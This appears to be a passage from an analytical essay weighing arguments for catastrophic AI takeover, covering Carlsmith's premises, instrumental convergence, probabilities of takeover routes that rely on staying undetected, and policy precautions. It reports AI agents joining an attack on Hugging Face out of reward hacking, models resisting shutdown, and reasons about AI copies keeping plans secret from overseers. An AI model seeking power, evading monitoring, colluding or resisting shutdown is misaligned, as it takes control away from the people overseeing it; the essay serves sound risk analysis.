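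Defenders can sometimes act before an attack reaches them. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that after recent advances in cryptography, the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers. Replacing vulnerable encryption closes every route that depends on breaking it, including routes nobody has thought of. But it can't protect messages an attacker has already copied, and until an organisation finishes the replacement, an attacker can look for systems that still use the old encryption.

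## How much the argument adds to the case for catastrophe

An AI system that could defeat every defender would still do no harm if nobody deployed it, or if its objective gave it no reason to attack. A full case for catastrophe therefore needs more than the claims of existence and reach. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) builds such a case from six premises about the years up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

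| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand the uses of power, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
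| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith calls the figure unstable because his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

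The argument about causal chains mainly supports the capability part of the first premise. Skill at planning or persuasion is dangerous only if a system can turn it into power, and the argument is that a long causal chain could let it do so with only a text channel. This gives no reason to expect harmful objectives or careless deployment. The argument is also somewhat relevant to the fifth premise, because a system needs a route past its opponents to disempower them. But Carlsmith points out that "better than human" is far from "arbitrarily capable", and that success also depends on the strength of the opposition.

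His figures put a rough limit on how much the dispute over reach can matter. If the fifth premise were certain, the total would rise from 5% to about 13%. If its probability were only 10%, the total would fall to 1.3%. The effect could be somewhat larger, because a system that expects to succeed has more reason to try. But even if the fourth premise were certain too, the total would be only about 20%. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely must therefore give the first three premises a much higher combined probability than he does.

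### Do most goals favour seeking power?

The third and fourth premises usually rest on instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that many agents would therefore pursue it. The case for catastrophe depends on the third, that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

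A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues seems to close part of this gap. Suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on and settle in one of nine other states. If we shuffle ten different rewards among the ten states, "off" gets the highest reward only one time in ten, so most shuffles favour staying on. Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states and there are nine others, the same count implies that 91% of shuffles favour Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably value all the dream states about equally, but then counting states isn't much evidence about shutdown either.

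Thorstad also objects that nobody draws an agent's values at random. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, that the case depends on whether power is useful for the goals future systems will actually have, which may not be typical of all possible goals.

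These are good objections to the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad is less convincing when he uses what a language model says as evidence of how it will act. He asked GPT-4o whether, given the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research, and it said it would not, on moral grounds. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. The case for catastrophe also doesn't need most systems to pursue power to a dangerous degree. If one in a hundred did, a thousand deployed systems would include about ten such systems, though people could use many of the others for defence.

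Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He models an agent that maximises expected utility, and represents ignorance of its goals with a randomly chosen utility function. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in this setting, but that this often isn't enough to predict what the agent will do, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the goal. For example, the power to bring about A or B is neither more nor less than the power to bring about C or D. But the power to bring about any of the four is at least as good as either, whatever the agent wants. He therefore expects convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

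This makes the use claim depend partly on the reach claim. Suppose a takeover would give a system everything it wants, a failed attempt would give it nothing, and ordinary work would give it 90% of what it wants. It would gain by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success were above 90%. If ordinary work would give it only 1%, any chance above 1% would be enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that taking over the universe requires so much effort that it is almost never the best way to achieve a human goal. She asks how much less effort it would have to require of an AI system before it became the obvious choice. For instance, an AI that wanted to raise Amazon's market share by broadly legal means might never find that murdering everyone was its best strategy.

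Tests on current models show some power-seeking, but not much. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave seven leading models 2,800 system-administration tasks, and its first count found signs of power-seeking in 51 of them (1.82%). A further check confirmed 40 of these and found the other 11 benign. The test easily detected the behaviour when researchers told models to pursue instrumental goals, so the low rate is probably not a failure of measurement.

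*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in Palisade's tests, models from different companies resisted shutdown at very different rates, with xAI's Grok 4 resisting most. That suggests training choices matter a good deal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that to show a catastrophic difficulty with shutdown, experiments would have to provide substantially more evidence, and the argument from instrumental convergence would need substantial extra assumptions.

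### Combining many routes

People who find each proposed route implausible may still worry about all of them together. If an AI system has twenty independent routes to a takeover, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

But the routes may all depend on the system staying undetected while it prepares. Suppose it has a 10% chance of managing this, and each of 20 routes then has an independent 5% chance of working. If the system stays undetected, the chance that at least one route works is 64%, so the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.64, or about 6%.

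| Number of routes | Independent | Shared condition with a 50% chance | Shared condition with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 9.9% |

As with the untested designs behind the microscopic factory, every route depends on the same condition, here that the system stays hidden, so the total can't be higher than the 10% chance of that happening. This is true even if the 5% for each route already allows for the risk of detection. Each route would then work half the time once the system had stayed hidden, and twenty routes would give a total of almost exactly 10%.

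In Carlsmith's case, these figures would replace the 40% for the fifth premise. With his other probabilities unchanged, the overall risk of catastrophe would be about 8% if the routes were independent and 0.8% if they shared the 10% condition. An estimate based only on the number of routes could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

Staying undetected is a plausible shared condition. Carlsmith notes that governments, banks, laboratories and computing centres will probably all have some monitoring, and that developing or manufacturing new technology can require infrastructure that people would notice. But he also thinks misaligned systems might at some point work in the open, perhaps with human support. If three of the twenty routes don't depend on secrecy, the total rises from 6% to 19%. In this example, defenders would gain more from finding and closing those three routes than from closing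 ten of the secret ones.

A system with twenty possible routes may also not get to try them all. Suppose it tries independent routes one after another, and each failure has a 50% chance of exposing it and ending the project. It then has a 9.5% chance of eventually succeeding, compared with 64% if failures never stopped it from trying again. Most of that 9.5% comes from the first two attempts, so the system would do better to look for one very reliable route than to collect many weak ones.

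### Can anyone test the claim?

Examining routes one at a time can't refute the claim that some route exists, because there may always be another. One successful takeover would prove the claim, but too late to be useful. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arguing that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but none about earlier ones. They were writing for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics think its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

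They mainly dispute the book's claim that AI systems trained by current methods will have alien motives. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. The suspicion is compatible with everything the colleague has done so far, but it is implausible without specific evidence.

Defenders of the argument reply that people should expect not to know the route a stronger mind would take, just as a beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's moves. This explains why our ignorance doesn't refute the reach claim, but it doesn't make our ignorance evidence for it. Suppose you are 50% confident that some future system could take over. You think people would have a 95% chance of failing to identify its route in advance if it could, and would certainly fail if no such route exists. Their failure should then lower your confidence slightly, to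 about 49%.

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objects to its insistence on empirical evidence. The objection is fair for the existence claim, because reasoning from physics can support it. But the reach claim is about what particular systems can do, and experiments can test it once someone specifies a level of ability, a channel and a length of time.

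Several results would count against the reach claim in this form. Newer models might stop doing better than older ones on well-defended networks where nobody has planted a route. A model that failed 300 independent attempts in a row on such a network would probably have a success rate below 1% there. The accuracy of AI forecasts might level off near that of the best human teams. Grace describes a world in which plans can become only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty makes them fail, and in which large improvements in advertising soon meet much stronger resistance. A decade like that, despite far more capable AI systems, would be strong evidence against long routes through society.

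The evidence so far is mixed. Two newer models found a way through AISI's hardened network after an older one had failed every time, which supports the reach claim. The Hugging Face agents worked together for days without finding a general way past the check they were trying to get past, but they are also older models now, and newer ones might find a way.

The use claim is harder to test. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to give "warning shots", such as breaking out of a contained environment or getting unauthorised access to resources. The incidents of 2026 fit this description. He also expects more capable systems to give fewer, because they can better predict which attempts people will detect. If misbehaviour became rare in a much stronger model, that could mean its training had worked or that it was waiting for a better opportunity.

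Barnett and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from experience. They argue that AI systems will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, as is true of Microsoft today. During this stage people can observe problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Barnett and colleagues also expect future risks to have precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this view, because it grew out of reward hacking, and afterwards OpenAI paused some of its training and people could study what had happened. But the attack also shows how much damage a familiar problem can do before anyone corrects it.

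Confident optimism is hard to test for the same reason as confident pessimism. Someone who expects powerful AI systems to leave people in control and someone who expects them to take over may predict nearly the same events until the day of an attempted takeover.

### Judging stories with many steps

People who can't test a claim tend to judge it by how convincing the story sounds. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) warns that detailed stories can seem more likely than they are. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but can only lower the chance that all of it is true. The microscopic factory is easier to picture than "an AI finds some way to overpower people", but it must be less likely because it is only one of those ways.

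Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

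A low estimate in 2015 may still have been reasonable. The clearer mistake was to ignore what success in the first four stages would show about Trump's strength when estimating the last two. According to Arbital, people also forget alternative ways of reaching the outcome and avoid giving any stage a very high probability. If ten stages each really have a 95% chance, the total is 60%, but a cautious person who gives each of them 80% gets 11%. Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether. He had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics as a bad example. In a reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepts that people can misuse the method.

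*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the same error in arguments that list alternatives. Someone who lists many ways for a thing to happen, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, can make almost anything look likely. If each of the twenty routes has a 1% chance of working rather than 5%, the chance that at least one works is 18% rather than 64%.

Yudkowsky's two warnings are compatible because they apply to different questions. One detailed story should usually get a low probability, but the probability of the outcome includes every story that ends the same way. Carlsmith's premises are broad enough to cover many stories, and he makes each probability conditional on the earlier premises. He also reworked his case with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent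 and was already used to thinking in six steps. He regards 5% as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false.

### The comparison with corporations

Grace tests the whole case by rewriting it with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that don't match humanity's, can do things no individual could, and seek power. If the original reasoning were sound as it stands, it would seem to imply that corporations will destroy the world. Corporations cause serious problems, but people mostly keep those problems under control.

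The comparison refutes the simple inference from capability and imperfect goals to catastrophe, but it does much less damage to the reach claim. Companies do take long, indirect routes, such as lobbying for years to change a law, and they correct course as they go. Grace accepts that something may make corporations safer, such as the people inside them, but she argues that anyone making the case for catastrophe must then identify it and show that AI systems lack it. Carlsmith had given such an answer in a footnote, arguing that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them, and that neither would be true of a corporation made up entirely of AI systems.

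Employees can refuse an order or report it. Suppose a company's illegal plan needs fifty people to keep quiet, and each independently has a 2% chance of speaking up. The plan stays secret 36% of the time. If the fifty workers are instead copies of one AI system that all make the same choice, with a 2% chance that they all speak up, the plan stays secret 98% of the time. Current agents can act somewhat like these copies. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack on Hugging Face.

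Grace's second point is harder to answer. People get most of their power from society, so a system slightly more intelligent than one person shouldn't be able to outdo everyone else. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of his time. Bales and colleagues suggest that capable AI systems could get round this by becoming very numerous, since software is easy to copy. Their power would then depend on how much computing they could get and how well they cooperated, both of which people could restrict.

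### What follows for precaution

The right precautions depend on which version of the argument is true. In a weak version, AI systems that people may soon build can find indirect routes to their objectives when they get feedback, but defenders can often block those routes. It then makes sense to monitor the systems, limit their access and share warnings. In a strong version, the systems will get past any restriction, so these measures would achieve almost nothing, and developers shouldn't build such systems until somebody can verify their objectives.

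The table compares three policies using invented probabilities of catastrophe. The last two columns show the overall risk for somebody who gives the strong version a 1% or a 10% chance of being true, and otherwise accepts the weak one.

| Policy | Risk if the weak version is true | Risk if the strong version is true | Overall, strong version at 1% | Overall, strong version at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
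| No precautions | 5% | 90% | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| Monitoring and limited access | 2.5% | 90% | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Waiting until objectives are verifiable | 1% | 20% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Monitoring removes about 42% of the risk for someone who gives the strong version a 1% chance, but only 17% for someone who gives it 10%. So a fairly small difference in confidence can lead reasonable people to recommend very different policies. Waiting does best in every column, but it delays any benefits the systems would bring, and it works only if other developers wait too. Carlsmith is pessimistic about this, because the least cautious developers put pressure on the rest.

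Thorstad thinks policymakers should have much stronger arguments before they devote so much attention to existential risk from AI. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as meant to be plausible rather than conclusive. A plausible argument is enough to justify modest precautions, since even a 1% chance of losing everything would be worth reducing. Drastic precautions, such as a long halt to development, need better evidence that the risk is large or that nothing less drastic would work.

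Developers could also tie precautions to measured ability and tighten them as systems improve. But Carlsmith warns that if highly capable systems arrive soon after the first serious warnings, research and policy won't have time to catch up. Developers would therefore have to set limits, and build the means to enforce them, before the first system reaches those limits.
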